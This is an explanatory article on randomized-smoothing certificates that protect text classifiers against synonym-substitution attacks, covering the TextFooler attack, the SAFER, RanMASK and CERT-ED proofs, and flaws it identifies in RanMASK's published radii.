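# Do randomized-smoothing certificates against word substitution survive attacks on the smoothed classifier?

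## What is a certificate against word substitution, and why would anyone attack it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an e-mail. Swapping a few words for synonyms often changes the label, even though a human reader sees no change in meaning. A certificate against word substitution is a mathematical guarantee that no swap from a stated set will change the label of a given text. Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such guarantees, and it works on large models. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the text and returns the most common label.

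### A one-word attack

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, report that a sentiment classifier labelled the short review "The tenderness of the piece is still intact." as positive, but labelled it negative when "untouched" replaced "intact". The classifier was built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers in this area usually test.

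The attacker picks replacements from a synonym table, which lists the permitted substitutes for each word. Researchers usually build the table from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar ways close together, after adjusting the vectors to push antonyms apart. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) start with each word's eight nearest neighbours and drop those that are too far away or make the sentence implausible.

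The choices multiply across a review, so even with only eight substitutes per word, the median review in IMDB (a standard collection of film reviews) has about 10^31 variants under this table, far too many to try. The defender also cannot treat all synonyms as one word. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words fell into a single group, which contained both "excellent" and "terrible".

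An attacker has an easier job, since one damaging variant is enough. TextFooler, an attack from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, collect up to 50 synonyms. Discard those with a different part of speech and those that shift the meaning of the sentence too far, as measured by a separate model.
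3. Try the remaining candidates. If any of them flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most, and move on to the next word.

This procedure reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. On one-sentence reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%.

Those figures are from 2019, but classifiers are still vulnerable. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of altered texts. In its most successful case, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. It changed almost twice as many words as the two rival attacks they ran, and it picks replacements by context without checking overall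 meaning, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from texts that a human would also read differently.

Because of that last worry, any guarantee has to specify in advance which altered texts it covers. The threat set contains all the texts the attacker may submit in place of the original. For word substitution, it normally contains every text that differs from the original in at most R words, where each new word comes from the table entry for the word it replaces. If R equals the length of the text, the attacker may replace every word at once.

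### Why defenders wanted proofs

The natural response to an attack is to train the classifier on attacked texts and attack it again. If the new attack fails, the defender learns only that the classifier resists that attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, so the defender has to show that none does.

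Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven appeared strong because of what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input does most harm, and these defences hid or scrambled it without removing the harmful inputs. Athalye and colleagues got round six of the seven completely and the other one in part.

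One form of scrambling was randomness. A defence would alter the input at random before classifying it, so that the gradient came out different each time. The remedy was to average the gradient over many random alterations. So a random vote is not in itself much of an obstacle to someone who knows about it, and if randomized smoothing offers more, the extra has to come from the proof. (Athalye and colleagues left two defences with provable claims out of the study.)

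Researchers responded by demanding adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence they target. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen defences it examined from the main conferences, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors. Often the inventors had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without asking what would beat theirs. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the resulting guidelines with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that attract attention, and names adversarial training (training on attacked examples) as one of the few methods that kept any advantage under this kind of scrutiny.

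Text classifiers have the same problem, though its size depends on how many variants of a text the attacker can choose from. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained a classifier against a known attack that could introduce up to three typing errors into a sentence. Accuracy under that attack was 74.9%, but it dropped to 25.8% when they tried every possible combination of three errors, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence. With synonym swaps instead, the sentences had at most 5,136 variants, and the gap was only about two points (76.8% against 74.6%). An IMDB review with 10^31 variants has too many to check, so nobody can measure the gap there directly.

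### The first certificates and their limits

The 2019 papers by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues both used interval bound propagation. A neural network handles each word as a vector. The method draws a box around the vectors of a word and its permitted substitutes, then computes a second box that must contain everything the first layer could output for inputs in the first box. It repeats this for each layer, up to the final scores. If the correct label scores highest at every point in the last box, no permitted substitution can change the prediction. This takes one pass through the network for the upper bounds and one for the lower, however many variants the text has.

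Jia and colleagues reported two measures that are common in this subject. Attacked accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with a certificate covering the whole threat set. Researchers want to know the accuracy against the worst text in the threat set. This is at most the attacked accuracy, because a better attack might exist, and at least the certified accuracy, because a classifier may be safe on a text without anyone being able to prove it.

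For their best IMDB model, the two figures were 75.0% and 74.2%, which leaves only a narrow range for the answer. For the same network with ordinary training, they were 7.9% and 0.1%. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

The boxes are too big. Each one contains many points that correspond to no actual text, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and warned that the bounds would probably loosen with depth. The version of BERT usually attacked has twelve layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable figure, which it attributes to the interval growing exponentially with depth. The 2019 methods are also hard to apply to BERT because they need one vector per whole word, and BERT splits words into pieces.

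### Certifying by vote

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs an ordinary model such as BERT, called the base classifier, on randomly altered copies of a text. Each copy might have every word replaced with a randomly chosen related word, or some words blanked out. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

Write f for the base classifier and Z for a random copy of the text x. The vote share of a label c is the probability that f returns c on such a copy:

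p_c(x) = P[f(Z) = c]

The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. If two texts differ in a few words, many of the random copies made from one could also be made from the other. Their vote shares therefore cannot differ much, so a label with a big enough lead on the original text keeps its lead on every text in the threat set. A certificate records that the lead is big enough. Some methods certify a number of changed words, and the largest number they can certify is the certified radius. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, certified more than half of the items in a news-topic collection against any change to five words.

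The smoothed classifier is an idealization, because it counts every possible copy. In practice, people run a sampled classifier, which counts only a finite number of randomly drawn copies. A toy example in Zeng and colleagues' paper shows the difference. An attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie", and the procedure blanks two of the five words. Of five copies drawn, three are classified as positive, one as negative and one as neutral, so positive wins. But there are ten ways to blank two words out of five. If the other five copies were all classified as negative, negative would win the full count six to three, and the smoothed classifier would disagree with the sampled one.

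Ten copies can all be counted, but a twenty-word sentence with 100 possible replacements for each word has 10^40 copies, so the count must be estimated from a sample. Only a larger sample can reduce the sampling error. Each certificate therefore has a failure probability, usually written alpha, which is the permitted chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate.

*CluCERT* (2025) still uses this approach for large language models, defining its smoothed classifier as a vote over randomly altered text.

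### An inference from 87.35%

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) applied this kind of smoothing to synonym substitution. They found that the TextFooler attack reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. They then smoothed BERT and computed a certified accuracy of 87.35% against an attacker who could replace every word in the review. They concluded that the smoothed model's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%.

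The SAFER paper reports a theoretical certified accuracy but no attack on the smoothed model. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) criticized it for lacking an evaluation on adversarial examples.

One can defend the omission. If the certificates are true, every certified review keeps its correct label against every attack inside the threat set, so running TextFooler within that set would be redundant. But the 87.35% came from a program that applied a theorem to a random sample of a neural network's votes, and it describes a classifier that nobody can run exactly. The inference from that number can fail in four places.

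The proof behind a certificate may contain a mistake, or it may rest on a condition that the application does not meet. SAFER's theorem assumes, for example, that a word and each of its synonyms have the same number of random replacements. Careful reading is the main way to catch either problem, though a successful attack can be the first sign of one.

Even with a correct theorem, a program has to estimate the true vote shares, which nobody knows, and allow for the error. Ye and colleagues do this with a statistical test, for which they give 1% as an example of the permitted error rate. At that rate, a text that does not deserve a certificate has at most a 1% chance of receiving one. But if a program uses a plain estimate where the theorem calls for a cautious bound, that limit no longer holds. The program can then certify texts where some member of the threat set does change the smoothed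 classifier's label, and these false certificates look the same as true ones.

Even if the theorem and the computation are both sound, the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, while the user runs a sampled version that takes a vote over a limited number of randomly altered copies of the text. An attacker who cannot change the winner of the full vote may still be able to shrink its lead enough that the sampled vote comes out wrong fairly often.

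The guarantee covers only texts in the threat set. Zeng and colleagues object that defenders cannot dictate which synonym table an attacker uses, and that real attacks also generate substitutes with BERT or misspell words. This limit also affects the comparison with TextFooler, which in its published form accepts synonyms down to a similarity of 0.7, whereas SAFER's table stops at 0.8. The two scores come from differently processed word vectors, so they are not strictly comparable, but the 87.35% can only bound an attack that keeps to SAFER's table. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a more striking case in image classifiers, where the "Shadow Attack" makes changes that exceed the certified bounds but that people do not notice, and the defence issues a "spoofed" certificate for the result.

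An attack on a certified classifier is worth running because these failures call for different responses. A label that flips on a text outside the threat set doesn't contradict any theorem, though it may matter a great deal to the user. If a certified label flips on a text inside the set, the first check is a much larger vote on that same text. If the original label returns, sampling error probably caused the flip. If the new label persists however many copies vote, the certificate was false. Either this is one of the rare failures that alpha allows, or the proof or the computation is wrong.

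## How is the guarantee derived, and why can no permitted substitution defeat it?

Each certificate in this section comes from calculating how many random copies the original text and an altered one can share. The base classifier gives a copy the same label whichever text it came from, so only copies that the texts do not share can change the result of the vote.

SAFER makes the copies by swapping in related words, while other methods blank words out or delete them. This choice determines which attacks the certificate covers.

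### Swapping in related words

In SAFER, Ye and colleagues define two sets for every word. The synonym set contains the words that the attacker may put in its place. The perturbation set, which can be much larger, contains the words that the defender uses to make random copies of the text. To make a copy, the program picks a replacement for each word independently, with every member of that word's perturbation set equally likely.

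Suppose the attacker replaces "good" with "fine". Each word has a perturbation set of 100 words, and 95 of these appear in both sets. The overlap is then 0.95. The attacker may have several synonyms to choose from, so the certificate uses the smallest overlap among them. If P_w is the perturbation set of a word w, then

o_w = the smallest value of |P_w ∩ P_v| / |P_w| over all permitted synonyms v of w

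Because the program makes its choices independently, the overlaps multiply. If the attacker may change R words, the worst case for the defender is a change to the R words with the smallest overlaps. The fraction of copies that the two texts do not share is then at most

q_X = 1 − (o_1 × o_2 × … × o_R)

where o_1 to o_R are the R smallest overlaps in the text. The proof takes four steps from here:

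1. If a word and its synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size, the original and the altered text have the same number of possible copies, all equally likely.
2. At least a fraction 1 − q_X of those copies can come from either text. They add the same amount to each label's vote share in both cases.
3. The other copies make up at most q_X of the vote. At worst, all of them voted for the correct label y before the attack and all of them vote for another label afterwards. So the share of y falls by at most q_X, and no other share rises by more than q_X.
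4. Let b be the runner-up on the original text. Even if y loses q_X and b gains q_X, y still wins as long as

p_y(x) − p_b(x) − 2q_X > 0

For example, a review might have a vote share of 0.95 for the positive label and 0.05 for the negative label. The attacker may replace two words, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. The product of the overlaps is 0.855, so q_X is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. Subtracting twice q_X from the lead of 0.90 leaves 0.61, which is above zero, so the program issues a certificate. However the attacker replaces those two words, the positive label keeps at least 80.5% of the vote.

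Now suppose the attacker may replace twenty words, each with an overlap of 0.97. Each replacement does less harm than before, but 0.97 to the twentieth power is only about 0.544, so q_X is about 0.456. Twice that is 0.912, slightly more than the lead of 0.90, so there is no certificate, although there would be one for nineteen words.

Step 1 requires the sets to be the same size, and the theorem can give wrong answers when they aren't. For example, a word might have a perturbation set of 50 words, and its synonym a set containing those 50 and 50 more. The formula gives an overlap of 50/50, or 1, which would mean that the substitution has no effect. But half of the altered text's copies are new, and the base classifier could label all of those differently.

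To build a word's perturbation set, Ye and colleagues link the word to its synonyms, those synonyms to theirs, and so on, until they have the whole group of connected words. If the group has fewer than K members (K is 100 by default), the whole group is the perturbation set. Otherwise, the set consists of the K members closest to the word. A word and its synonym always belong to the same group, so their sets are the same size.

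This in turn requires synonymy to be symmetric, which is the theorem's other assumption. It holds in SAFER because two words count as synonyms when the similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8, and that similarity is the same whichever word comes first. Anyone who uses the formula with a different synonym table has to check both conditions again.

### How every word can be open to attack

SAFER's main results are for an attacker who may replace every word in the text. Certifying a prediction against such an attacker seems hopeless given the twenty-word example. In a 200-word review, an overlap of 0.97 for each word would put q_X above 0.99. Even if every copy voted for the correct label, a certificate would need an average overlap of more than 0.996.

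When a group has K members or fewer, all its words have the same perturbation set and the overlap is exactly 1, so replacing one of them with another doesn't change the smoothed classifier's vote. A word with no synonyms in the table can't be replaced. Only words from groups larger than K can lower the product.

So a larger K gives more certificates, but it also puts less closely related words into the random copies. K stops the defender from sampling across the whole of a group like the one in which Jia and colleagues found both "excellent" and "terrible". Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off on IMDB with a small convolutional network:

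| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 points |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 points |

At K = 1000 the program can certify nearly every review that the classifier gets right, but the classifier gets a third of all reviews wrong. At K = 20 the classifier is accurate, but the program can certify a much smaller share of the reviews it gets right. Certified accuracy is highest at K = 100, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews.

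Ye and colleagues compared this network with the two interval-bound methods from 2019, which they retrained. They used 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews, with 5,000 random copies of each. On IMDB, SAFER certified 81.16%, against 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues and 78.74% for the other method. A lead of 1.4 points on 1,250 reviews could be chance. On Amazon, which has five labels, SAFER reached 24.92%, against 14.00% and 12.36%. That difference is too large to be chance, although three out of four reviews still did not get a correct, certified label.

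The bigger gain on IMDB came from changing the base classifier. Ye and colleagues reached 82.03% with a network that reads characters and 87.35% with BERT, the result discussed in the last section.

### Blanking words out

SAFER's certificate covers only the substitutions in its synonym table. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced a method for images that, when applied to text, covers any replacement word. It keeps k randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the others. Zeng and colleagues later applied the idea to words in RanMASK, with a modified bound that needs its own proof. The original bound applies directly to text.

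Take a text of h words, of which the program keeps k, and an attacker who changes d words. If none of the k kept words is among the d changed ones, the blanked copy is identical for both texts. There are C(h, k) ways of choosing k words out of h, and C(h−d, k) of these avoid the changed words. The fraction of copies that contain a changed word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k)

No permitted substitution can change a label's vote share by more than Δ. If the correct label's share minus Δ is still above 0.5, the label keeps its majority and the program can issue a certificate.

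A 38-word news item has 73,815 possible copies that keep 4 words. If the attacker changes 5 words, 40,920 of those copies contain none of the changed words. Delta is then about 0.446, so the correct label needs a vote share above 0.946. With 6 changed words, Delta rises to 0.513, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Keeping only 2 words would allow certificates for up to 10 changed words, but the base classifier would then have to recognise the topic from two words.

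Levine and Feizi found the same trade-off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When they kept 5 pixels in each copy, the smoothed classifier was right on 32% of the images. With 45 pixels it was right on 96.7%, and for at least half of the images they could certify the correct label against any change to 8 pixels. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but halved the median certificate to 4 pixels, because more of the copies contained a changed pixel.

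If there are more than two labels, the defender can compare the leader with the runner-up, as in SAFER, and require a lead of more than 2Δ. In the news example, shares of 0.93 and 0.03 would pass this test, although 0.93 is too low for the simpler test. But the program then has to bound the shares of all the labels at once, which Levine and Feizi warn can increase the estimation error when there are many labels.

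Blanking also works better than inserting a random value. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gave guarantees for a scheme that either keeps a pixel or sets it to a random value. Its median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for blanking. Levine and Feizi argue that a base classifier can tell which pixels are missing when they are blank, whereas a random value looks like any other pixel.

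Delta depends only on how many words the attacker changes, so the guarantee is the same whether "good" becomes "fine" or "dreadful". The defender therefore doesn't have to guess the attacker's synonym table. But if a review's verdict rests on one adjective, a classifier that keeps its label when the attacker reverses that adjective is wrong. Requiring the label to stay the same is more reasonable for spam or news topics, where the evidence is spread over many words.

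### Deleting words

A certificate against substitutions does not cover a text with one word added, and some published attacks add words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by deleting each word independently with probability p_del and closing the gaps.

Suppose that the attacker replaces r words, and imagine the program deleting the same positions from both texts. With probability p_del^r it deletes all r changed positions, and the two copies are then identical. The vote shares can therefore differ by at most 1 − p_del^r. Putting this in place of q_X in the SAFER condition and solving for r gives the certified radius:

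r = log(1 − (μ_y − μ_b)/2) / log(p_del), rounded down

Here μ_y is a lower bound on the leading label's vote share and μ_b an upper bound on the runner-up's.

With p_del = 0.9 and bounds of 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9, or about 5.67, which rounds down to 5 edits. Replacing five words can move the vote shares by at most 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41, which is less than 0.45, half of the 0.90 lead. Replacing six could move them by 0.47, enough to change the winner.

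Added and removed words make the two texts differ in length. The proof lines them up by their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A copy that contains only words from this list can come from either text. The longer text produces it less often because the program must delete more words, and the proof corrects for this.

For a given number of edits, replacements are the worst case, so the formula above covers any mixture of replaced, added and removed words. Random deletion protects against insertion because the program can happen to delete the added words, leaving a copy of the original.

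Weaker attackers allow larger radii. With the same numbers, a certificate for the original text covers 6 edits if the attacker may only add words to it, and 21 if the attacker may only remove them. (The CERT-ED paper lists these two formulas the other way round. It computes the certificate on the text as received and asks which originals an attacker could have started from.)

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a model in the BERT family, on five text datasets. Their best results required deleting 80% to 95% of the words. The median certified radius was 2 edits for film reviews and news topics, 6 for spam e-mails and one dataset of unreliable news, and 8 for satirical news articles, which average 385 words. Accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, the largest loss among the five datasets.

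*CERT-ED*'s two-edit guarantee is not directly comparable to SAFER's, because the two allow very different attacks. SAFER lets the attacker replace every word, but only with close synonyms from a short list, and never lets the attacker add a word. The attacker in *CERT-ED* may write anything in the permitted number of places. On the satirical articles, the median certificate covers more than 10^54 different texts.

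### Why knowing the defence does not help the attacker

These proofs depend on the vote shares on the original text, the procedure for making copies, and the number of words the attacker may change, but not on the attacker's method. The resulting limit holds for every text in the threat set, and an attacker can only choose one of those texts. Knowledge and computing power may help the attacker choose a better text, but the limit applies even to the best one.

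*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which introduced random deletion for detecting malicious software, explicitly assumes an attacker who knows the base classifier, the smoothed classifier, the source of randomness and the certification scheme, and who has unlimited computation. It certified 91% of its test files against any edit of up to 128 bytes, using on the order of 1,000 model queries per file. Checking every possible edit would have taken more than 10^308 queries.

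Athalye and colleagues broke earlier random defences by averaging over random copies. An attacker can use the same method here to search for the altered text where the correct label has the smallest lead. If the original text has a valid certificate, that lead is still above zero.

Knowing the model's weights doesn't help an attacker defeat the certificate, because the proofs assume nothing about the base classifier except its vote shares. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues require the certificate to hold for every base classifier with the observed vote share on the original text. Ye and colleagues do the same in their formal proof by considering the worst function consistent with that share. The defender's model is one of these functions, so the bound holds for it, whatever weaknesses it has.

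The usual way to find the worst function is to use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) bases its proof for images on this lemma. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that the least robust model gives the correct label to copies that are likely to come from the original text and unlikely to come from the altered one.

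*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for the worst classifier as a knapsack problem. Each solution selects the randomized copies of the text that the classifier labels correctly. The selected copies' probabilities under the original text must add up to the correct label's vote share on that text. The worst classifier meets this requirement with the smallest total probability under the altered text, and that total is the vote share that the correct label keeps after the attack.

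In SAFER, copies that only the original text can produce add nothing to the probability of label y on the substituted text. The worst-case classifier therefore assigns y to those copies first, and they fill up to q_X of the quota. The rest must come from shared copies, which add exactly as much to that probability as they fill. The total is p_y − q_X, as in step 3 of the proof above. Huang and colleagues found the Neyman-Pearson approach intractable for random deletion, so their proof uses common subsequences.

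The argument assumes that the base classifier and the perturbation sets stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can retrain the model or edit those sets. The proofs also use exact vote shares, which a program can only estimate from a finite sample.

A certificate's usefulness depends on the vote shares behind it. None of the theorems requires special training, but ordinary models tend to do badly on texts with most of the words missing or replaced, so all three methods train the base classifier on randomly altered examples. If that training fails, the proof still holds, but the program can issue few certificates.

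### What a missing certificate means

Ye and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. For any pair of vote shares, they construct a base classifier that has exactly those shares on the original text and loses the full q_X on one of the permitted alterations, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares.

In the twenty-word example, the original text has a 95% positive vote, and the altered text cannot produce 45.6% of the original's copies. The worst classifier labels all of those copies positive, along with just enough of the shared copies to reach 95%. It labels all other copies negative, including those that only the altered text can produce. The substitution therefore lowers the positive share to 49.4%, which flips the label.

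This is a strange classifier. With perturbation sets of 100 words and an overlap of 0.97, three words are in the set for "good" but not the set for "fine", and another three are only in the set for "fine". The classifier would have to treat the first three as signs of a positive review and the other three as signs of a negative one, and do something similar at all twenty positions. Training on sentiment doesn't reward a model for following the boundaries of synonym lists, so a trained model will probably do about as well on copies of the altered text as on copies of the original, unless the attacker has found words on which it is unusually weak.

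Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to text and images together in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They write that their bound is tight if only the clean vote share is known, but they list as a limitation that the worst-case base classifier "may be overly pessimistic".

Levine and Feizi's experiment on MNIST gives an idea of the size of the gap. The median certificate covered 8 changed pixels. They then attacked the smoothed classifier on 275 images with a search that needs only its outputs. The attack needed a median of 31 pixels, even though they counted it as a success whenever the classifier declined to answer. The median number of pixels an attacker must change lies somewhere between the two.

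A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed. At K = 100, SAFER's convolutional network classified 88.09% of the reviews correctly and certified 81.16%. In the roughly 7% of reviews that make up the difference, the predicted label is correct but the proof fails. An attacker might be able to flip anywhere from none to all of those labels, and only an attack can show how many.

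Extra information about the base classifier can close some of the gap. Lee and colleagues obtain larger guarantees by assuming the classifier is a decision tree, which makes decisions through a fixed series of simple tests. Delattre and colleagues suggest using limits on how quickly a network's output can change with its input. Chen and colleagues get a somewhat tighter bound using only the fact that a classifier answers yes or no on each copy, so the worst case can't split a copy between two labels.

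Readers can also use tightness to check published results. SAFER's bound is the best possible given only the vote shares, and the same argument about shared copies applies to Levine and Feizi's bound for blanked words. If a paper reports larger certified radii from the same vote shares and the same random copies, its proof must establish and use some further fact about the base classifier.

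## Which published certificates rest on a step that has not been proved?

RanMASK's certificates are larger than Levine and Feizi's bound allows for the same vote share and the same random copies, so the method must use an extra fact about the base classifier. Zeng and colleagues introduce one, and their theorem about it is correct, but the program that computes the certificates replaces this fact with an average.

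### RanMASK's theorem and RanMASK's program

RanMASK replaces a fixed percentage of the words in a text with the mask symbol that BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in during pretraining. Its base classifier is RoBERTa, fine-tuned on masked texts. The certification tests use 1,000 masked copies of each text to choose a label and 5,000 to compute the certificate, with a failure probability of 5%.

Levine and Feizi's bound subtracts all of Δ, the fraction of copies that keep a changed word, as if every one of those copies had voted for the correct label before the attack. Zeng and colleagues point out that some of them may have voted for another label from the start. They define β as the correct label's vote share among the copies that keep a changed word, and they prove that

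p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ

Copies with a changed word contributed βΔ to the correct label's share, p, so the attacker can lower that share by at most βΔ. If p − βΔ is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier still predicts the correct label. Setting β to 1 gives Levine and Feizi's bound.

However, β depends on which words the attacker changes, and the defender doesn't know these when issuing the certificate. A certificate against every attack needs the largest β over all the positions the attacker could choose. Zeng and colleagues instead averaged β over randomly chosen positions, drawing 200 sets of positions and 10,000 copies, using texts from AG News (short news items sorted by topic) and SST2 (single sentences from film reviews). The average was almost identical to the overall vote share p, so their program uses p in place of β.

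The experiment was bound to find β close to p, because every copy keeps the same number of words, so a random set of positions is equally likely to overlap with any of the copies. Averaged over random positions, β exactly equals p, whatever the base classifier does. The tiny differences that Zeng and colleagues measured are sampling noise, and the experiment provides no evidence about an attacker who chooses the positions on purpose.

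### A false certificate on ten words

A small example, not taken from the RanMASK paper, shows what can go wrong. Readers can check it against the definitions above.

A text has ten words and the program keeps three, so there are 120 possible copies. One word, w, appears in 36 of them. The base classifier returns label A on all 36 and on 54 of the other 84, and B on the remaining 30. The vote share of A is 90/120, or 0.75.

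Any single word appears in 30% of the copies, so Δ is 0.3 for one changed word. The program computes

0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525

This is above 0.5, so the text passes the test for any change to one word.

The attacker now replaces w with a word that makes the base classifier return B on every copy that keeps the new word. A loses 36 votes, leaving it with 54 out of 120, or 0.45. B wins with 0.55, so the certificate was false. A larger sample would not have helped, because these figures already count every copy.

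For an attack on w, the true β is 1, so the theorem gives 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 and no certificate. The other nine positions have an average β of about 0.72, which lowers the average over all ten to 0.75, the β that the program used.

Sentiment classifiers could easily behave like this. Zeng and colleagues discuss a text in which every word is neutral except the positive word "love". Copies that keep "love" will mostly vote positive, and the other copies contain little evidence of sentiment. Almost all the reliable votes then depend on one position, and an attacker who ranks words by importance, as TextFooler does, will find it quickly.

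The paper's definition of an adversarial text requires a similar meaning, but the proof never uses that requirement. Objecting that replacing "love" with "hate" changes the meaning therefore cannot make up for a wrong β. The attacker also doesn't always need an antonym, since replacing "intact" with "untouched" was enough to flip BERT's prediction.

### How many certificates depend on the shortcut

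With β set to 1, a label passes if its vote share is above 0.5 + Δ. With β replaced by p, it passes if the share is above 0.5/(1 − Δ), which is lower. Only vote shares between these two thresholds are in dispute. For a 38-word news item with four words kept, the thresholds are:

| Changed words | Δ | Share needed with the shortcut | Share needed with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.559 | 0.605 |
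| 2 | 0.202 | 0.627 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 0.791 |
| 4 | 0.372 | 0.796 | 0.872 |
| 5 | 0.446 | 0.902 | 0.946 |

The thresholds differ by at most 8.6 percentage points for any text length, and they are equal when Δ reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, both tests fail even for a unanimous vote. Therefore, if the shortcut certifies some number of changed words, the other test could also certify that number for at least one classifier.

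On a text of this length, the shortcut adds at most one word to the radius. For a news item with a vote share of 0.92, the shortcut certifies five words, while the test with β = 1 certifies only four. At a share of 0.96, both certify five. Many certificates are unaffected, particularly for texts on which nearly all the copies agree.

A disputed certificate may still be true. It is false only if the correct label's votes are concentrated on copies that contain the attacked words, and a program could check this using the 5,000 labelled copies of the text it already has. For one changed word, it can count how many votes for the correct label are at risk at each of the 38 positions. For five changed words, it would have to repeat the count for 501,942 sets of positions, but this needs no further calls to the model. The program would use the largest loss it finds and divide the failure probability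 among all the sets. This would preserve any real advantage β offers.

Zeng and colleagues use the shortcut inconsistently. In a passage on very short texts, they put the required vote share for a three-word text at 0.83, which is correct with β = 1. For a five-word text with one word kept and one changed, they give the shortcut's threshold of 0.62, whereas β = 1 would make it 0.70.

### One word too many

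RanMASK's published radii have another problem, unrelated to β. The procedure printed in the paper tests zero changed words, then one, then two, and so on until the test fails, and then returns the number that failed. If a text passes for four words and fails for five, the procedure returns five instead of four.

The published results appear to contain this error. The table below gives the accuracy and median radius that Zeng and colleagues report for AG News. The last column, calculated from Δ, gives the largest radius that even a unanimous vote could justify on a 38-word item.

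| Words masked | Accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius at 38 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 65% | 95.0% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 85% | 92.2% | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 10 |

In the first eight rows, the reported median is exactly one more than the largest possible radius. The first row is the easiest to check. With 40% of the words masked, each word appears in about 60% of the copies, so an attacker who changes one word can influence a majority of the vote. The theorem cannot certify a single changed word there, whatever the value of β. (The limits shift slightly with the length of the text, but 38 words is typical for AG News.)

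The paper's main result, a median of five words at 90% masking, is possible in principle. But if the same procedure produced it, the program established only four words.

A later re-run supports this reading. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues trained and certified their own version of RanMASK on AG News. Their median radii were 2, 4 and 4 words at 80%, 90% and 95% masking, each one word smaller than the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues had reported. The counting error would produce the same difference. This isn't conclusive, because the re-run used 4,000 copies for each certificate instead of 5,000, and *CERT-ED* does not state which β it used. Setting β to 1 could also have reduced the radius by a word. Still, four words is the safer figure for AG News.

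*CERT-ED*'s own results pass the same check. When the program deletes half the words, its formula allows a radius of one edit only if the vote is known to be unanimous, which no finite sample can establish. Huang and colleagues report a median radius of zero at that deletion rate on all five datasets.

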